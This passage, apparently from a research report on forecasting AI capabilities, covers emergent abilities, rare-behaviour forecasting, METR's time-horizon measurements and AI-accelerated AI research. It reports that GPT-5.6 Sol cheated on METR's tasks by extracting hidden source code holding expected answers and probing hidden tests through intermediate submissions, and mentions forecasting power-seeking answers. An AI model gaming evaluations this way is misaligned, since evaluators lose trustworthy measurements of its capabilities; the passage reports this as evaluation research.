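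Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed sudden abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full marks if the model puts the highest probability on the right option and no marks otherwise. They also created jumps in image models by choosing a suitable cutoff for success.

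Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved even while the scores were still close to random, but they noted that they couldn't use this to predict when the scores would rise.

Some later results are difficult to explain by scoring alone. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used a continuous measure, the probability that models gave to the right option, on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Performance still rose sharply only after the loss fell below a certain level. Forecasters can predict the loss, so knowing that level in advance would help them, but the paper found it using models that had already passed it.

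*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in their random seed, which determines, for example, a model's starting values. The models' results on addition fell into two clusters, even under a continuous measure. If large models behave the same way, the best possible forecast for some abilities is the probability that the next training run will produce them.

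Researchers also disagree about how to recognise a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues used a score that divides the total rise by the typical step between neighbouring models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models would score only 8.5, too low to count as a jump, although the last step is 70 points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that a claim of sudden ability is stronger when the jump persists across different metrics, subsets of questions and prompts, and when there is evidence of a mechanism inside the model. As of October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

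Schaeffer and colleagues probably explain many of the original examples, but they don't claim that models never gain abilities suddenly. For some harms, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. If a break-in takes 20 steps and any failure ends it, raising accuracy per step from 80% to 99% raises the attacker's success rate from 1% to 82%. But a skilled attacker who can repair a failed step gets some use out of the weaker model too.

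Accuracy per step is still worth tracking, because it starts to rise long before the success rate does. But a useful forecast requires measuring it very precisely. With 20 steps, an increase from 98% to 99% per step raises the share of fully correct answers from 67% to 82%. With 100 steps, it raises the share from 13% to 37%. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false.

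### Whether loss predicts task performance

A forecaster who can predict a model's loss still has to work out what score that loss implies on a particular task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported a simple relationship between loss and task scores. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much to fit, or showed no trend.

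The results also depended on the details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared two research projects' results on ten tasks that both had used. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one project's models followed a clean scaling law, while the other's alternately improved and worsened. The projects' versions of the test differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project found no trend because its models' losses were too similar to reveal one.

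These results come from only two projects, and the models in one of them had at most a billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for the largest GPT-3. Small models score close to chance on many tasks, which makes irregular results more likely. Lourie and colleagues say that better methods may solve some of the problems. Still, the results are consistent with the backtests by Pimpale and colleagues, in which a composite of many benchmarks gave better forecasts than fitting each benchmark directly. A model's overall capability seems easier to predict than which tasks it will be able to do.

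### Forecasting rare behaviour

After training, developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but users may send it billions a day, so behaviour too rare to show up in testing can still occur in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues developed a way to forecast such behaviour (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested Anthropic's models.

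A model's answers to the same query vary, so a query that almost always produces a refusal may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. For a specific answer, a developer can calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each token, without waiting for the answer to appear.

Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) falls roughly as a power law in n, where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. To forecast Q(n) for larger numbers of queries, they fit this power law to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extrapolate.

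Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a chance of at least one in a million of producing the harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has a chance of at least one in 10,000. In powers of ten, those chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplied the exponent by two thirds. Continuing at that rate gives:

| Number of queries | Expected chance for the riskiest query | Basis |
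|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The developer would almost certainly see no harmful answer in the test, but should expect some users to find a query that works after a few dozen tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the test sizes they tried, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Their method also did well at forecasting whether a model would choose power-seeking answers under some of the instructions that businesses might give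 it, but the questions were multiple choice and may not reflect how the model acts in practice.

The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion in use is a millionfold increase. The method also assumes that queries in use resemble those in the test. Attackers change their queries when one fails, so the true risk could be much higher than forecast. Jones and colleagues suggest running the forecast continuously on real usage, which would partly solve this problem and make the forecast a form of monitoring.

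### The trend break of 2024

Scaling laws describe what happens when developers make the same kind of model larger, but the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024, improved on earlier models mainly through a new method. Using data to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before, at about 15 points a year instead of about 8. Epoch AI warns that its scores for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. The growth of METR's time horizons accelerated less, by 40%, in October 2024.

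The estimated break comes five months before the models that are supposed to have caused it, possibly because of how Epoch AI fitted the data. A bent line can't include a sudden jump, so a jump in the data makes the bend appear earlier. Epoch AI got a better fit with separate lines for reasoning models and other models, in which reasoning models start with a one-off jump and then improve two to three times as fast. In a later analysis, Epoch AI put the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. Lines with those slopes that cross in April are about 3 points apart by September, so a 3-point jump would be enough to explain the early date.

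A forecaster could not have known all this in September 2024. A single model above the trend line might reflect a measurement error, a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Each implies a different forecast, and forecasters can't tell which explanation is right until they have results from later models.

The evidence for faster growth built up slowly in Epoch AI's scores. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, and its o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025. That is a rise of 4.4 points in four months, or about 13 points a year, well above the old pace of 8. But each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. If the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the pace runs from about 7 to 20 points a year. That range includes the old pace, so although the jump was fairly clear by April 2025, it was not yet clear that growth had sped up.

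*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested how soon an automatic check could detect such a break. The check fits a bent line to the record scores and raises an alarm if the slope at least doubles at the bend. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. If one period in five contained a real acceleration, and the check caught every one, only about 40% of its alarms would be correct.

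On the historical data, the check measured growth at 1.95 times its earlier pace, just under the alarm level of 2, so the rule would have missed the 2024 break even with more than a year of data. The researchers published this result in November 2025, 19 months after the estimated break and 14 months after the first reasoning models. METR had reported a possible acceleration in its own data earlier that year. A forecaster who kept using the old pace until the November paper would have been about 11 index points too low, or nine months of progress at the new pace.

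Some of the delay came from the lack of a good index, and forecasters could notice the next break sooner. But they will still have to wait for several new models before they can measure the new pace.

### Reasoning from the difficulty of tasks

Erdil (2025), a former Epoch AI researcher, argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation is the wrong method for predicting abilities that AI doesn't yet have. He accepts that it is often the more reliable way to predict progress on tasks that models can already do to some extent. For tasks they can't yet do, he thinks forecasters should judge how hard a task is from what the human brain needs to do it, how much training data exists and how easily developers can check the results.

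Erdil's main evidence is that people have predicted the future badly when they relied on the AI of their own time. A 2016 list of what AI could do included none of the abilities that mattered most in 2025, such as programming, mathematics and answering questions. He makes the same criticism of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu's figure rests on estimates that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that automation would be worth the cost in 23% of those. Erdil objects that the share of tasks AI can do won't stay the same for ten years.

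Erdil's own estimate starts from the brain, which performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ over the first 30 years of life. Developers already have that much computation, so he concludes that they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He estimates that finding one would take at most 10⁴⁵ operations, an upper limit on what evolution could have used, and that developers have already used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. He treats every power of ten between the two as equally likely to be the amount needed. Using a thousand times more computation by 2030 would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, which gives a 16% to 20% chance of finding the algorithm. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, and gets a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the real chance is significantly higher, because developers could make up for a worse algorithm with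 more computation.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely, which has little evidence for or against it. Computation alone would have been a poor guide, since Google's PaLM used 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 2022, more than Erdil's figure for a human upbringing, and was far from human-level. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a similar argument in 1999 to predict human-level AI in 2029, and his forecast can't be scored yet either.

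Reasoning about which tasks are hard for computers has also led people to underestimate AI. Erdil criticises the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne for writing in 2013 that computers could only do tasks for which a programmer could specify the procedure. He counts this as extrapolation, but it is also an argument about which tasks are intrinsically hard, and it was wrong. GPT-3's developers made a similar mistake when their model did no better than chance at telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame, but Wei and colleagues report that PaLM later managed the task with the same basic design and more computation.

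Erdil's argument is strongest for tasks on which every model scores zero, because there is no trend to extrapolate. But some of those scores are zero only because the test has too few questions to detect rare correct answers. The smaller GPT-3 models seemed unable to add four-digit numbers until Schaeffer and colleagues gave them more questions, which revealed a trend.

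## The length of task that AI can complete

METR's time horizon uses both very short tasks and tasks that take people more than a day, so weak and strong models can be compared on the same scale. That scale is human working time, which has no upper limit.

METR introduced this measure in March 2025, and the trend in its chart soon became the best known in AI. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. People have drawn conclusions from the chart that METR never did. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that it doesn't measure how many jobs AI could replace or how likely an AI takeover is.

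### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses the time a task takes human experts as a stand-in for its difficulty, based on two observations in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). AI agents often had the skills for each step of a task but struggled to string many steps together, and the time human experts took strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes some of the hardest tasks look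 shorter than they are. When METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking the task.

The model then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated, and METR normally counts those as failures. To the results it fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

p(t) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

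Here σ is the same S-curve that forecasters use for benchmark scores, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%. For a model with h = 4 hours and β = 0.6, the curve gives:

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 95% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
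| 4 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 20% |

This model's 50% time horizon is 4 hours and its 80% time horizon is 48 minutes. Neither figure measures how long the AI can work on its own. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons of record-setting models:

log₂ h = a + b × release date

The doubling time is 1/b, so a slope of 2 per year means the horizon doubles every six months. METR found that this exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. METR also rejects an S-curve, because growth in the horizon has shown no sign of slowing, and without a slowdown, small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

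### Several doubling times from one series

In January 2026, METR replaced its original set of 170 tasks with a set of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1. The first five rows below are from METR's announcement of the new set, and the last is from Cotra.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
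| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Nobody disputes that the horizon grew quickly. How quickly depends on where the line starts and which tasks METR used:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
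|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| From 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17 times |

The first row is the "seven months" figure from the 2025 paper. It barely changed in January, partly because METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and kept its old estimates for them.

The start date affects the forecast most. A forecaster who thinks that progress changed pace in 2024 will use the last row, and one who thinks that recent models did well by chance will use the first. Their forecasts for one year ahead will differ by a factor of almost five.

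Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. He had also seen reasonably compelling arguments for much faster progress, which might have meant that AI could complete eight-hour tasks by August. GPT-5 came out that month with an estimated task length of 214 minutes, even on a newer set of tasks that gives higher estimates. Central estimates did not pass eight hours until Opus 4.6, six months later.

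METR's changes to its tasks also made the measured trend faster, though the models were the same. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Its estimates of the task length that two versions of GPT-4 could complete fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The trend line got steeper because the estimates fell for the older models and rose for the newer one.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tested whether a single conversion factor could link the old and new estimates. He plotted the logarithm of the new estimates against the logarithm of the old ones for seven models. A single factor of any size would give a slope of 1. He found a slope of 1.206, so a doubling on the old scale corresponds to multiplying by about 2.3 on the new one. The 95% interval, 1.021 to 1.390, only just excludes 1. Reliably detecting a 10% departure from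 1 would require about 31 models tested both ways.

The 88.6-day figure may also be too short, regardless of the revision, because it includes models from 2024 whose horizons were only a few minutes. Fithian found that, in that range, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI.

### A forecast for February 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5. A forecaster who started from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes could have predicted its horizon with either trend:

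- With a doubling time of 196.5 days, 320 × 2^(73/196.5) = 414 minutes, or 6.9 hours.
- With a doubling time of 88.6 days, 320 × 2^(73/88.6) = 566 minutes, or 9.4 hours.

The measured horizon of about 12 hours was higher than both forecasts and, taken at face value, implies a doubling time of 62 days. But the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours includes both forecasts and is compatible with anything from no growth since Opus 4.5 to a doubling every 20 days. Because the two models attempted the same tasks, they share some of the error, so the comparison between them is more precise than the interval suggests, though it still couldn't show which trend was right.

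The two measurements also aren't fully comparable. METR published the 320-minute estimate before 3 March, when it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The 12-hour estimate includes the correction. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's estimate by the full 20%, the two forecasts would fall to 5.5 and 7.6 hours, and the 12-hour result would exceed them by even more.

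The trends are easier to tell apart over a longer period. Extending them from Opus 4.5 to the end of 2026 gives tasks of 22 hours on the slower trend and 124 hours on the faster one.

Cotra's January median of 24 hours is close to the slower figure. She withdrew it in March and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours, closer to the faster figure. Cotra, who now works at METR, gave little weight to the exact 12-hour figure. She was more impressed that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of those reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. She thought agents were unlikely to still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

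Changing the forecast was reasonable, but the score should be based on the January forecast. A forecaster who is scored on forecasts revised as the results come in will always look well calibrated.

Cotra also doubts that the measure makes sense for very long tasks. A month-long software project, unlike a small bug fix, can be split into parts that several people work on separately. If an agent can do 80-hour tasks reliably, perhaps a group of agents, some acting as managers, could make steady progress on a project of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly might itself be a two-month task. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

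### Too few long tasks

To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Most of the original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less, as METR (2026) acknowledged in a February progress report. The January set raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This reduced the uncertainty for Opus 4.5, whose upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

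The new set remained able to measure the best models for only about fourteen weeks. METR announced it on 29 January. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but could report only that its horizon was at least 16 hours. METR also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

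OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then exposed a different weakness. When METR (2026) tested it in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained. METR calculated the horizon three ways:

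| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimates are so far apart because there are few long tasks. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data on several of the long tasks. It considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest estimate puts Sol about level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos.

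Which forecast looks more accurate also depends on the scoring rule. The slow trend, extended from Opus 4.5 to the date of METR's report, 26 June, predicts 11.3 hours, and the fast trend predicts 28. Someone who counts cheating as failure could conclude that the slow trend was exactly right, but leaving the cheating out would make even the fast trend look too slow.

METR still had to decide whether Sol was dangerous. It concluded from other benchmark scores provided by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. That was probably the best it could do. But monitoring is supposed to catch models that depart from the trend, and here METR had to rely partly on the trend in place of the missing measurement. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change any of its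 conclusions.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November, METR published results from a new set of tasks, which includes more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR found for models since 2024 but much shorter than the original seven months.

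When OpenAI began to release Astra on 3 September, the slow trend from Opus 4.5 stood at 14 hours and the fast one at 49. The result, "about a working week", is about 40 hours, which is much closer to the fast trend. The comparison is rough because "about a working week" is vague and the new tasks may have stretched the scale again, as the January ones did.

It also gives an early indication of how accurate Cotra's forecasts will be. If the horizon was 40 hours in early September and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 85 hours by the end of the year. That would be well above the 40 hours she gave as her 80th percentile in January, and somewhat below her revised guess.

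The choice of trend mattered a great deal to anyone who needed to prepare. Suppose a government had decided in November 2025 to have a new safeguard ready before AI could do 40-hour tasks. It would have had until June 2027 according to the slow trend, or August 2026 according to the fast one. If Astra reached 40 hours in September 2026, a government that planned by the slow trend would have been nine months late. Direct measurement would have given it no advance warning either, because the old tasks couldn't measure a horizon that long and the new results came out eleven weeks after OpenAI began to release Astra.

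The models did much worse on work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

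Training methods probably explain the weak results on open-ended tasks. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's successful attempts, so it is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by the results and that much more work was needed to understand them.

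With every design scored as useless, forecasters have no trend to extend yet. A finer scale than useful or not useful might reveal one.

### Objections and METR's replies

The writer Nathan Witkin and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus are prominent critics of the chart. They object, among other things, that the tasks are unrealistic, that too few people set the human times, and that 50% is too low a bar. Marcus grants in *The latest AI scaling graph* that some of it makes sense.

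METR accepts much of the criticism that its tasks are unrealistic. They are self-contained and precisely specified, and a program can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that can't be scored that way. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when their work is judged as a whole rather than only by automatic tests. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer with little background could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project might need much less time. Thompson reports that Sydney Von Arx of METR's technical staff has said people are "reading too much into the graph".

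METR's defence is that the pace of growth may carry over to other work even if the horizons themselves don't. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, with very different horizons. The pace alone would be enough for some forecasts, but not for predicting when AI will be able to do a particular job. The measured horizon can be a poor guide to performance on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. The pace is also disputed. Naam argues that horizons on real research work are growing much more slowly than the chart implies, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put success on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks at only 46% in October.

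The shortage of human testers matters more if it distorts only the times for long tasks. METR replies that its testers are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, but it accepts that its times are probably too long, because the testers lack a regular employee's background. If every time were too long by the same factor, the horizons would be wrong but the doubling time would not change. An error in only the long tasks would change the doubling time too. From the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 3.5 to 320 minutes in 986 days, doubling every 151 days. If the long tasks really took people half as long as METR thought, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 160 minutes and the doubling time 179 days. An error of this size is quite possible because METR had timed people on so few of its longest tasks, and the critics seem to be right on this point.

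Part of the objection to the 50% bar is that some uses need a higher success rate. According to a comment on Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a 50% success rate is very valuable when a person checks the output and keeps only the good results, but a disaster when the output goes straight to a customer. Commercial use without such checks needs roughly 95% to 99.9%. In the example curve above, the model with a four-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of about one minute at 99%.

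METR does not report the 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. METR says the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar speeds, and it expects the same at higher success rates.

A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the old tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users who learn which tasks the model always completes can rely on it for those. Attackers can try many times, so a success rate below 50% may be enough for them.

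### Dependence on one source

Forecasters would worry less about these weaknesses if several independent groups measured the same thing. In a single-author preprint with data up to 12 August 2026, Costa collected 71 quantitative results for 62 AI systems. Of these, 52 (73.2%) came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. By a measure of how evenly results are spread across sources, this is equivalent to having fewer than two sources of equal size. The 52 results are useful, but they share the same tasks and scoring, so if METR's tasks are unusual, all 52 will be biased in the same way.

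Costa set out to forecast capabilities from training computation but found that the public data didn't allow it. Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon. Developers of closed models, which users can access only through the company, rarely publish the amount of computation, and 19 of the 27 closed systems had no estimate. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run, had an estimate of computation but no time horizon. With both figures for so few systems, a forecaster can't separate the effect of more computation from that of better methods, and so can't predict how the time horizon would change if computation grew more slowly.

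He chose the 62 systems himself, so the percentages describe his collection and not the whole field. The gap for open-weight models is partly due to his use of the newer scale, because METR had measured several of them on the old one, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. But METR also has limited staff and doesn't promise to cover every notable model, open or closed. By August it had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

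## How much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results for the next generation of models. If this speeds up research, better models arrive sooner and can speed it up further, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. A forecast that extends the old trend would then be too low, and the error would keep growing.

Outsiders can't measure well how much AI speeds up AI research because they see only released models. In autumn 2026 they got some evidence from inside AI companies. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and found faster progress than the scores of released models had shown. OpenAI and Google published how often AI succeeded at the companies' own research work, and these rates were far below what the benchmark trends implied.

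### What forecasters expected

The best-known forecast is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. It describes month by month how one company might automate its research and reach superhuman AI by the end of 2027. In the scenario, AI makes the company's algorithmic progress (better methods rather than more computation) 50% faster in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. According to Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the group also expected that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take them more than a year.

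When the AI Futures Project graded its forecasts for 2025, it found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. It later put the figure nearer 75%. If AI progressed at 65% of the predicted pace from April 2025 onward, an event that its scenario placed at the end of 2027 would come in mid-2029. At 75%, it would come at the end of 2028. The group has since revised its forecasts, but Naam notes that it still expects runaway progress fairly soon.

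Other forecasters expected AI to help much less. Greenblatt predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, and METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration either.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

METR carried out its assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computation and headcount, records of code and of spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages, which Anthropic redacted heavily before publication.

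In the main finding that survived, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of Epoch AI's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project also judged from all the evidence that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

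Mowshowitz writes that, based only on the public scores of released models, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. Forecasters had faced the same ambiguity with the first reasoning models in 2024. This time, later models that could help settle the question already existed, but only inside Anthropic. It finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Once METR included the unreleased models, a single jump no longer fitted the data.

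Anthropic's published estimates had been rising too. In September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document describing a new model's test results) put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's own figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to METR's explanation in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The estimates are compatible because 1.5 is a lower bound and 1.7 is well within METR's interval. Access to the unreleased models raised the estimate only slightly, but it made the acceleration much harder to dismiss.

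The baseline may exaggerate the result. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and Naam thinks much of the later acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. If the old pace was 20% below normal, the new pace would be only 1.5 times normal.

OpenAI had less catching up to do, and its figures show a much smaller difference. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, so OpenAI's pace is only about 17% higher. But the two figures cover different periods, and OpenAI may have had a smaller speed-up than Anthropic.

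METR also says its estimate could be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen further and the index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but considers this estimate very uncertain. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions are still secondary.

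If Anthropic's old pace was 1 and its new pace is 1.9, the 80% figure implies that AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without that contribution the pace would have been 1.18, so AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6. The true effect may be larger, because AI was already helping somewhat in the baseline years.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. Users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort, and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. For example, if AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the work as a whole is only about twice as fast (0.45 + 0.55/12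 ≈ 0.5 of the original time).

METR (2026) had already concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a literal fourfold gain would mean Anthropic was indifferent between having its AI tools and having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The essay considers this very unlikely.

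Counts of code are more objective but also hard to interpret. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree (Kwa 2026). Even if he is right, doubling researchers' output might not double the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power for experiments.

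OpenAI asked its research staff what they would give up to keep the latest coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team with the agents and 60% of its people gets as much done as the full team would without them, each person is getting about 1.7 times as much done (1/0.6). The question was hypothetical, and teams may have assumed that they could choose which colleagues to lose. Still, people probably answer more carefully when asked what they would give up than when asked only to estimate a speedup multiple.

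According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find instead that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and their analysis does not determine how much came from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration.

Both could be right, because training computation is only one input. Companies also pay for staff, data, experiments and AI agents. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, which would come to about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. An economist could count this as higher spending, while METR could count the resulting speed-up as an effect of AI. The distinction matters for forecasts because, if the speed-up depends on spending ever more on agents, it will fade when budgets stop growing, unless the agents become cheaper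 or better.

### Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold

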